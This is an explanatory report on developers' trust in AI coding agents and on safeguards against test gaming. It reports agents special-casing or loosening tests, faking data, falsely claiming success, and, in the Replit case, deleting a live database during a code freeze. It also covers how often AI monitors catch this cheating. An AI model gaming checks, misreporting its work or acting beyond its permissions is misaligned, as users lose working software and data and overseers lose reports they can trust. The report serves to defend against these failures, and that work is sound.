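Employers also push developers to use AI. @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that 51% of technical managers in the same survey said their organisations track how many tokens developers use, though only 30% of managers called this one of the most useful measures of AI's effect. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, and suggests that executive sponsorship is part of the reason. Pressure can also come from outside the company. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), the engineer Marc Backes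 says, "If I don't keep up, I will be left behind", though his manager isn't pushing him to use AI.

Some developers use AI only for work where mistakes do little harm. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, the published counts imply that about 65% had no plans to use AI for deploying and monitoring software, compared with 24% for writing code. (Stack Overflow's figure of 76% for deployment and monitoring appears to be based only on developers who had ruled out AI for at least one task.) Many developers do use AI for higher-stakes work. ITPro reports that 88% of respondents to Sonar's survey used AI for prototypes and 58% used it for business-critical internal software.

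Developers' opinions may also lag behind changes in the models. Stack Overflow's 2025 respondents answered about four months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which special-cased tests far more often than its successors. Someone who gave up on agents that spring could still report distrust a year later. This explanation is plausible and fits the fall in distrust that DORA found, but none of these surveys followed the same people from one year to the next.

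### Comparing trust with behaviour

Records of what developers do are a useful check on what they say. Opsera (2026), which sells software for managing development work, analysed data from more than 250,000 developers and found that AI-generated pull requests wait 4.6 times as long for review as human-written ones. Opsera calls this a "trust deficit". Reviewers might put off a pull request because they distrust it, but also because it is long or they have many others to review. The drop in human review at the company that doubled its output looks more like growing reliance on unchecked code, though neither set of records includes what the reviewers thought.

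To measure the gap between trust and checking, a researcher would need data on both from the same developers. She could ask 200 developers how much they trust their agents, use their editor logs to see which changes they opened and ran before merging, and then test the merged code. The tests are needed to judge whether the developers' trust is warranted, because a developer who checks little may be right to do so if her agent rarely makes mistakes.

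Surveys can't show how much of developers' distrust comes from test gaming, or whether any of it does. The list of frustrations with AI tools in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey has no option for weakened tests or for false claims that the work is done. A developer who found a function special-cased to pass the tests would probably tick "almost right, but not quite", as would one whose agent had misunderstood the request.

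A better survey question would be, "In the past month, have you found a test that an agent deleted, skipped or loosened without permission?" Developers could still report only what they had noticed. If agents became better at hiding faults from tests and reviewers, fewer developers would answer yes, and stated trust could rise while the code got worse.

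## Users who cannot check the code themselves

Most of the people in these surveys can at least read the code they distrust, but many vibe coders can't. Vibe coding means building software by instructing an AI without reading the code it writes, and it has attracted people who have never programmed. They can judge the software only by the running program, the agent's messages and perhaps a green mark when the tests pass.

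### What shows on the screen

Passing tests are weaker evidence of a working program for vibe coders than for professionals. The agent has often written both the tests and the program, so nobody else has decided what the right answers are, and vibe coders can't read the tests to see what they check.

| What the agent did | What she sees | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Special-cased some inputs | Correct answers to the examples in her request | Trying different examples |
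| Deleted or weakened a test | A green mark | Nothing, until the fault it hid turns up |
| Silenced a type checker or linter | Nothing, or one warning fewer | Nothing, until the fault it hid turns up |
| Added a silent fallback | A normal-looking page | Entering something distinctive and looking for it |
| Claimed success falsely | A confident message | Using the feature |
| Changed more than she asked | Often nothing | Noticing that another page has changed |

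When something looks wrong, the user sees the symptom but not its cause. She will usually describe it to the same agent, which can fix the cause or just remove the symptom, and she may not be able to tell which it did.

### A booking site with invented customers

Ines is a hypothetical pottery teacher who has never written a program. She asks an agent for a website where customers can book one of the eight places in her Saturday class, and for a private dashboard that lists the bookings.

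The agent doesn't have the right password for the database, so the site can't connect to it. The agent writes a fallback that shows six sample bookings whenever the connection fails. It also makes the booking form thank the customer whether or not the form has saved anything. When it finishes, the agent tells Ines that her dashboard is live.

Ines sees six names and two free places on the dashboard, as she hoped, and shares the link. Nine people book. The site shows each of them a thank-you message but doesn't save their bookings. On Saturday she sets out six aprons, and nine people who aren't on her list arrive.

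She could have caught this in a minute by booking a place under the name "Zebra Test" and looking for it on the dashboard. But if she then told the agent that her booking was missing, it might make a careless fix that stores new bookings only in her browser. Zebra Test would then appear on her laptop, and she would have to open the dashboard on her phone to find out that the site still doesn't save bookings anywhere else.

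Even a proper fix may leave the fallback in place. If the database password expires three months later, the six invented customers will reappear, and Ines will no longer be testing. A programmer could find the fallback in seconds by searching the code for one of the customers' names.

### Nine days on Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin complained of fake data while building an app on Replit, a service where users describe software to an agent and publish the result. He lost a database shortly afterward. The app was for SaaStr, a community he founded for people who run business software companies.

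The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows a Replit user's posts. He built a prototype within hours and called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he ran up $607.70 in charges on top of his subscription. On 17 July, according to TechTarget, he wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and had lied about a unit test.

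On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, a period in which he had forbidden changes. According to the agent, Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version, couldn't recover the data, but on 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The next day he complained that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. In a video, he also said the agent had created a database of 4,000 records of fictional people.

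Many of the most quoted details come from the agent's replies when Lemkin demanded an explanation. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent claimed to have "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the disaster 95 out of 100 when he asked.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
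| The agent ignored the freeze | Lemkin's posts; Masad acknowledged the complaint |
| It wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies | The agent's count, which SaaStr later repeated |
| It invented data and lied about a unit test | Lemkin's posts, without the full session log |
| It destroyed "months of work" | The agent's statement; Lemkin was on day nine and recovered the data |
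| Rollback was impossible | The agent's statement, which was false |
| It "panicked" | The agent's statement only |

Such a confession is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command, because a model writes it afterwards in response to a question, and Lemkin had already described a catastrophe in his questions.

The false statement about rollback may not have been a lie either. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but also lists its lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups as one of the causes. The Stack, which was sceptical of the affair, noted that Replit's public quick-start guide already described rollback, including for databases, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim without reading any code. He told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

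The Stack also noted that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and suggested that "production" was a grand word for a project he had built so quickly. According to its report, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had found that both models sometimes special-cased tests, but that finding doesn't explain this incident. The invented data and the false claim about a test resemble the behaviour described in earlier sections, but the deletion doesn't, since nobody has suggested that it made a test pass. The deletion happened because the agent broke an instruction and the service let it reach live data. SaaStr accepts part of the blame because its team hadn't realised that the preview and the live app shared one database.

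### What Replit changed

According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours that Replit would separate apps' development and live databases and restrict the agent to the development database by default. He also promised easier restoration and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

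Replit's current documentation describes the two databases as separate systems. It also warns that publishing an update that changes the database's structure can still cause downtime or data loss without careful planning. This warning is hard to act on for users who can't tell whether an update changes the structure.

Replit has since enabled its agent to test apps in a real browser. According to Replit's guide, the user can watch the cursor click through the app and replay the video. This suits people who can't read code, though the agent may enter mock data and writes the test summary itself. A ZenML summary of Replit's work reports that, in internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first wrote them, and that non-technical users found manual testing tedious. If each feature independently had a 30% chance of being broken, only about 3% of ten-feature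 apps would have no broken features (0.7¹⁰).

### Nine kinds of failure, and who would notice

The nine failure patterns in Columbia DAPLab's January 2026 study are the most useful guide to what goes wrong in apps like these. According to the researchers, many of the failures happen because users describe what they see, while agents work from the code.

The examples below are theirs, and the last column is a judgement about a user who only looks at the app.

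| Pattern | Example | Would a non-programmer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Display doesn't match the request | A calendar grid appears as one long column | Yes, at once |
| App loses track of its current state | Dragging a task puts the list in the wrong order | Yes, on trying it |
| Wrong business rule | A discount applies to items instead of the whole order | Only by checking the sums |
| Data errors | An update uses the wrong ID for a ticket | Yes, if she checks the ticket afterwards |
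| Failed outside service | Fixed text replaces an AI summary | Perhaps, after several entries |
| Security hole | Ordinary users get answers from private code | Probably not |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup | No |
| Poor grasp of the codebase | The agent rewrites a tool it could have imported | No |
| Hidden errors | The screen stays on "Generating…" | Yes, but not the reason |

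The discount shows how a reasonable test can miss a fault. The shop in the example takes 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's version takes 10% off each item over $40. If the owner tries one item at $50, both versions charge $45. If she tries two items at $30, the correct total is $54 and the agent's version charges $60. To catch the fault, she would have to choose a basket like the second and work out the correct total herself.

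Some of the most serious bugs in vibe-coded software are among those a vibe coder is least likely to notice. For example, a page that shows private information to strangers may look normal to its owner. Columbia DAPLab describes traditional bugs as visible and vibe coding bugs as silent, but vibe coding also produces visible nuisances, such as a misshapen calendar, and programmers wrote silent bugs long before agents existed.

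### How vibe coders test their work

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who vibe code. All three groups had similar opinions of the code, including that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems, but they handled it differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers also tended to agree that they give up on debugging because they can't understand the code, while professionals tended to disagree.

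All three groups generally agreed that they run the code to see whether it works and that they hand some of the checking to the AI. An earlier review by the same team, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), had found these habits, along with skipped testing and uncritical trust, in 518 first-hand accounts from blogs, forums and similar sources.

The survey data are self-reported, and the differences between the groups were modest. The findings also apply more to chatbots than to coding agents, because 78% of the non-developers used ChatGPT and only 2% used Cursor. Experience group no longer predicted who checks once the researchers controlled for how people spend their time. People who did more programming without AI checked more often, and nearly half of the non-developers never program without it.

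Using AI may also make coding practice less effective. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a randomised experiment by Anthropic researchers, who concluded that using a conversational assistant "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". A learner who relies on an agent could therefore finish more exercises while getting worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

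When an app breaks, a non-programmer's obvious response is to paste the error message back to the agent. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a user who pasted 31 error messages in a row. This is risky with a model that games checks, because a user who asks only for the error to go away will accept a silent fallback as readily as a repair. Repeated failures can add to the risk, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to special-case tests after them.

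Many scientists can read code, but they often write programs to find out something nobody knows yet, so they can't always recognise a wrong answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of one recent task each, collected in summer 2025. Of these researchers, 52.8% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The share who wrote tests may be higher, because the analysis counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the researcher clearly meant a test suite.

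Running the code won't reveal a silent fallback, because the code still runs without an error. O'Brien and colleagues also found that researchers' confidence in their own checking wasn't reliably linked to how they had checked, but rose with their confidence in the tool and in themselves. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI's ability at the task more than their own. Coding errors had forced researchers to retract findings in healthcare and public policy well before these tools arrived, but a scientist can now produce far more code that she hasn't read.

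### When it doesn't matter much

Karpathy had "throwaway weekend projects" in mind when he coined the term "vibe coding", and much vibe coding is still like that. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, 65% of non-developers vibe coded as a hobby or creative pursuit, 56% for personal projects, and only 17% for production work in their jobs. Test gaming does little harm in a project such as an app that picks films for a family, where a special case written to pass a test leads someone to watch the wrong film.

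Comparing these programs with professionally written ones is also a bit unfair, because nobody was going to pay a professional to write them. Non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that vibe coding lets them build software they couldn't have built otherwise. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a professor of primary school studies describes building an app to manage school trips. She wrote a specification, tested the result and had its bugs fixed. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got the app she needed without expert help. This is one self-reported success by someone already confident with AI tools, but it shows that a person who can't read code can still test a program seriously if she knows the job it has to do.

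### Other people's money, health and data

The trip organiser knows what a correct list of children looks like, but she is much less likely to know whether a stranger could open that list from the internet. If the list included allergies, a missing entry could put a child in hospital, and the parents would have had no say in whether anyone read the code.

A hobbyist who builds an app for herself is affected by its faults and sees most of them, because she uses it every day. That feedback disappears when an app serves other people. If Ines's site overcharges a customer by £2, the customer may never notice, or may not come back. If a reminder app shows a default dose when the real one fails to load, the patient has no reason to suspect that the dose is wrong. Some of the harm is also permanent. Lemkin recovered his database with a rollback, but medical records that strangers have copied can't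 be made private again.

SaaStr concluded that these services suit prototypes and non-critical apps, and that critical business systems still need traditional development practices. That is sensible, but the deciding factor should be how much a failure could harm other people, whether or not the app is for a business. A volunteer's free app for sharing patients' medication lists can do serious harm on its first day. A sales chart that only its maker uses can be wrong for a month without hurting anyone else. Ines could run her booking site without anyone reading the code while it only holds places in a pottery class, provided she keeps trying it from her phone. Once it takes card payments or asks about medical conditions, she needs someone who can read the code.

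## Safeguards developers use, and how well they work

Even people who can read code rarely have time to read all of it, so developers rely on other safeguards. The weakest depend on the agent following instructions, and the strongest check its work against evidence it can't change. No study has compared them all on one project, so any ranking is partly a matter of judgement.

### Written instructions and permission to stop

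Most coding agents read a project file such as AGENTS.md at the start of a session. Adding a rule against weakening tests takes a minute and can prevent misunderstandings about which files the agent may edit.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against agents' real commits. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either every time or never. The results exaggerate this split, because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. The method also couldn't check instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in the files.

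The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. *ImpossibleBench* alters tests so that they contradict the specification. Its loosest instructions told agents to pass all the tests without modifying them, while its strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The paper also tested letting agents give up by submitting a phrase that ended the run and flagged the task for a person.

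| Countermeasure | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Performance on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions, single-file tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | No significant change |
| Strictest instructions, single-file tasks | o3 | Over 85% | 33% | No significant change |
| A way to give up, multi-file tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | "Relatively small" loss |
| A way to give up, multi-file tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% | "Relatively small" loss |
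| One submission instead of up to ten, multi-file tasks | Average of all models | 38% | 33% | Fell from 83% to 80% |

Strict wording did much less on the multi-file tasks, which are closer to real work. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Giving agents a way to give up worked far better for OpenAI's models but made much less difference to Opus 4.1. One likely reason is that, in the standard set-up, the instructions told the agent to stop, but the software reported each failure and sent it back to work.

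A team undermines its own instruction if it tells an agent to report impossible tasks and then reruns it until CI is green. The agent really has permission to stop only if the team accepts a failing pull request with a good explanation. Somebody then has to read the explanation, and the agent will sometimes stop unnecessarily. The instruction also doesn't help when the agent doesn't notice a problem.

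### Tests that the agent writes for its own code

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test first and then the code to pass it. Telling an agent to work this way sounds sensible, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, gave a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, 100 SWE-bench tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Previously passing tests that broke | Patches that broke at least one test |
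|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 31 | 6.08% | 26 of 86 |
| Told to write tests first | 31 | 9.94% | 25 of 75 |
| Told to write tests first, with a list of existing tests at risk | 29 | 1.82% | 25 of 74 |

The researchers conclude that test-first instructions do harm unless the agent also knows which tests to check, but the number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Four patches caused 683 of the 799 failures in the second condition, and on those four tasks the agent with the list produced no patch, so it could not cause any failures. A list of relevant tests is easy to provide and probably useful, but this experiment is too small to show how much it helps.

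Agents' own tests may not help them much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared six models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83% of tasks and solved 74.4% of all tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 0.6% and solved 71.8%. When the researchers changed four agents' prompts so that they wrote more or fewer tests, the results barely changed. Discouraging tests saved a good deal of computing and only modestly reduced the number of tasks solved.

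Many of these files printed values for the agent to look at more often than they checked them, so they weren't really tests. The study also measured only whether the tests helped with the task at hand, but a good test is most valuable later, when it catches somebody else's mistake.

An agent that misunderstands a task can also write tests that reflect the same misunderstanding. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect fixes and had a model write tests to tell them apart. Only 26.8% of the fixes that passed its tests were correct, and further training raised this to 41.7%. The figures depend partly on how many wrong fixes the collection contained, but they are a good reason not to merge a change just because it passes the agent's own tests.

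Mohsin and colleagues also ran the new test on the code without the fix, where it should fail, a simple check that any team can copy. A search that included this check solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and took about half as many steps. The search also varied where and how the agent tried to fix each bug, so the improvement can't be attributed to the check alone.

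### AI reviewers

A separate AI reviewer costs little and finds a lot of ordinary bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested reviewers on 1,000 past pull requests, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 did best, naming the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. A review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

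Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people found the other half later. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers missed. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of all the bugs, so a team gains from using both. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, though, so it doesn't measure how much time developers would spend on mistaken comments.

The AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug introduced by a bug fix were about half their odds of catching one introduced by a new feature. A reviewer that caught 70% of the bugs in new features would catch about 55% in comparable bug fixes. On two large company codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find. The reviewers rarely ran the code, and some relied on misleading descriptions or comments.

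An earlier benchmark, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), reported weaker results, with AI reviewers identifying only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. It used older tools, and a review counted as successful only if a second agent could use its comments to fix the code.

*ImpossibleBench* measured how well AI monitors detect test gaming. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single-file tasks, but on multi-file tasks Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Today's models would probably do better, but the drop on multi-file tasks fits what Yang and colleagues found.

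In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reports that reviewers assessed fairly simple work reasonably well when he told them not to trust existing write-ups. On harder work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers missed much more when he hadn't told them what to look for. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to more lenient reviews.

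A person should therefore write the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer should see the original request and the code but not the agent's summary. Demanding more rigour can make the reviewer reject more correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), asking the older model GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on one set of small problems cut wrong approvals from 19 to 0 but raised wrong rejections from 184 to 451, each of which a developer would have to investigate.

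### Protecting the tests that already exist

The safeguards in this group don't rely on a model's judgement. The mildest is an alert when a pull request reduces the number of tests that run, skips more of them or adds ignore comments. It takes an afternoon to set up, and it catches deleted tests and silenced warnings that a busy reviewer might miss. It can't catch a loosened assertion, because the number of tests stays the same. It will also flag legitimate changes, such as the removal of an obsolete test.

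Running all the checks again on a clean copy of the project, outside the agent's session, catches false or outdated claims that the tests pass. It also catches code that works only because of something left over on the agent's machine. The rerun takes only computer time. CI should restore the approved tests and settings first, so that it doesn't run versions the agent has weakened.

Code-hosting sites can block a merge until a named colleague has approved any change to the test folder or the CI settings. This catches loosened assertions as well as deleted tests, if the colleague reads the change carefully. According to the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), to tell a repaired test from a weakened one, the reviewer needs to know what changed, why, and whether anything besides the edited test still supports the original requirement. Requiring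 approval also delays every legitimate test repair.

A team can also let the agent read the tests but not edit them. In *ImpossibleBench*, this worked particularly well with Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests. Agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as with full access. Read-only tests don't prevent special-casing. They also stop an agent from repairing a faulty mock or an outdated test, so the agent needs a way to report such problems.

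### Tests the agent hasn't seen

Held-out tests catch code that special-cases the visible tests. Hiding all the tests nearly ended successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, presumably because they had lost useful feedback. Leaving most tests visible and holding back a few is usually better, though somebody has to write the held-out tests and store them where the agent can't read them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a set-up with read-only visible tests, hidden tests in separate storage, and a final run in a separate environment.

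A second agent can write the held-out tests. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write its own tests for them. Another copy of the model, in a new session, then wrote tests from the specification and added more after seeing the code. Of 46 planted faults, the builder's tests caught 85.1% on average, and the separate tester's caught 95.4%.

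Most of the extra faults involved details that the builder had got right but never tested. For example, a repeated payment request must not charge a user twice, even if she has logged in again between requests. The builder handled this correctly, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it.

The experiment provides little evidence about gaming, because the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs. The result also depends on only 12 faults, since the two sets of tests did equally well on the other 34. The separate tester used about 126,000 extra tokens per run. Its tests wrongly blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, even after the researchers allowed for a defect in their test software.

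GPT-5.5, from another company, did no better as the tester than the builder had done on its own. This suggests that a new session matters more than a model from a different company, but one such pair of models isn't enough to prove that mixing companies is useless. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter division of labour, in which only the tester can approve the final submission. The coder gets written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves.

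### Mutation testing, small changes and a demonstration

Mutation testing plants faults in code to see whether the tests catch them. It exposes weak assertions and tests that check nothing, whether a person or a model wrote them. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* reports that, in one group of projects, 14.5% of Claude Code's tests were vacuous, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones and 7.8% of Codex's. The tests Codex added caught an average of 0.59 planted faults each, while Claude Code's caught 0.14.

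The main drawback of planting faults is the time it takes. If a test suite takes 30 seconds, trying 200 faults one after another takes 100 minutes, while trying only ten, in the lines that changed, takes five minutes. A person still has to compare the expected values in the tests with the requirement.

Keeping changes small makes every kind of review easier, though it doesn't catch problems by itself. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change, even after controlling for other differences. Splitting the work takes planning, creates more pull requests to approve, and can hide a problem that appears only when the pieces are combined.

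The strongest everyday check is often to run the finished program on an example that the agent hasn't seen. This can expose special cases, silent fallbacks and false claims of success, because the developer looks at the result rather than a report about it. The check takes a few minutes and covers only what she tries. The system in *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) automates part of this by putting each version of a web application online and running acceptance tests on the live application. If the agent wrote those tests, though, somebody should still try an example of her own.

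### A routine for a small team

A team of three could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. A developer writes down the requirement and turns one example into a test. A colleague approves the test before the agent starts.
2. The agent makes one fix per pull request. It may leave a test failing if it explains why.
3. CI takes a clean copy of the project, restores the approved tests and settings, and runs every check. It also runs any new or edited test on the old code, and reports missing tests and extra ignore comments.
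4. A colleague must approve any edit to an existing test.
5. An AI reviewer in a new session reads the requirement and the code, but not the agent's description.
6. The developer tries the program on a new example and merges the change.

For code that handles money or dates, the team also runs mutation testing on the changed lines.

Suppose the example shop promises delivery in two working days. A customer who orders on Friday 6 November 2026 should get her parcel on Tuesday 10 November, but the program counts Saturday as a working day and promises Monday. The developer writes a test for this order and asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent leaves the function alone and loosens the assertion:

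```python
# approved test
assert delivery_date(date(2026, 11, 6)) == date(2026, 11, 10)

# the agent's version
assert delivery_date(date(2026, 11, 6)) > date(2026, 11, 6)
```

The new assertion accepts any date after the order, so the test passes in the agent's session, and the agent reports that it has fixed the weekend bug.

Step 3 stops the change. CI restores the approved test, which expects 10 November and gets 9 November, and the pull request turns red. The table shows what each safeguard would have done on its own:

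| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission to leave a test failing | No help, because the agent didn't use it |
| Alert for missing tests | No alert, because the number of tests is the same |
| Clean run with the approved tests | **Fails and blocks the merge** |
| Running the edited test on the old code | The test passes there too, so it is no evidence of a fix |
| Approval of test changes | Stops the change if the colleague reads the line carefully |
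| AI reviewer | Would probably notice, but might not |
| Trying an order for Friday 13 November | The program promises Monday 16 November instead of Tuesday 17 November |

If the agent had instead written a special case for 6 November, the approved test would have passed. The AI reviewer might have noticed the odd line of code, and the developer's trial order for 13 November would have exposed the fault.

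The routine might take 15 minutes for a small fix, plus about $3 for the AI review. That is too much for a change to the wording of a web page, where steps 2 and 3 would be enough. It is reasonable for delivery dates, though its success still depends on the examples people choose. If the function also ignores Christmas Day, the shop won't find out until somebody tries an order in late December.
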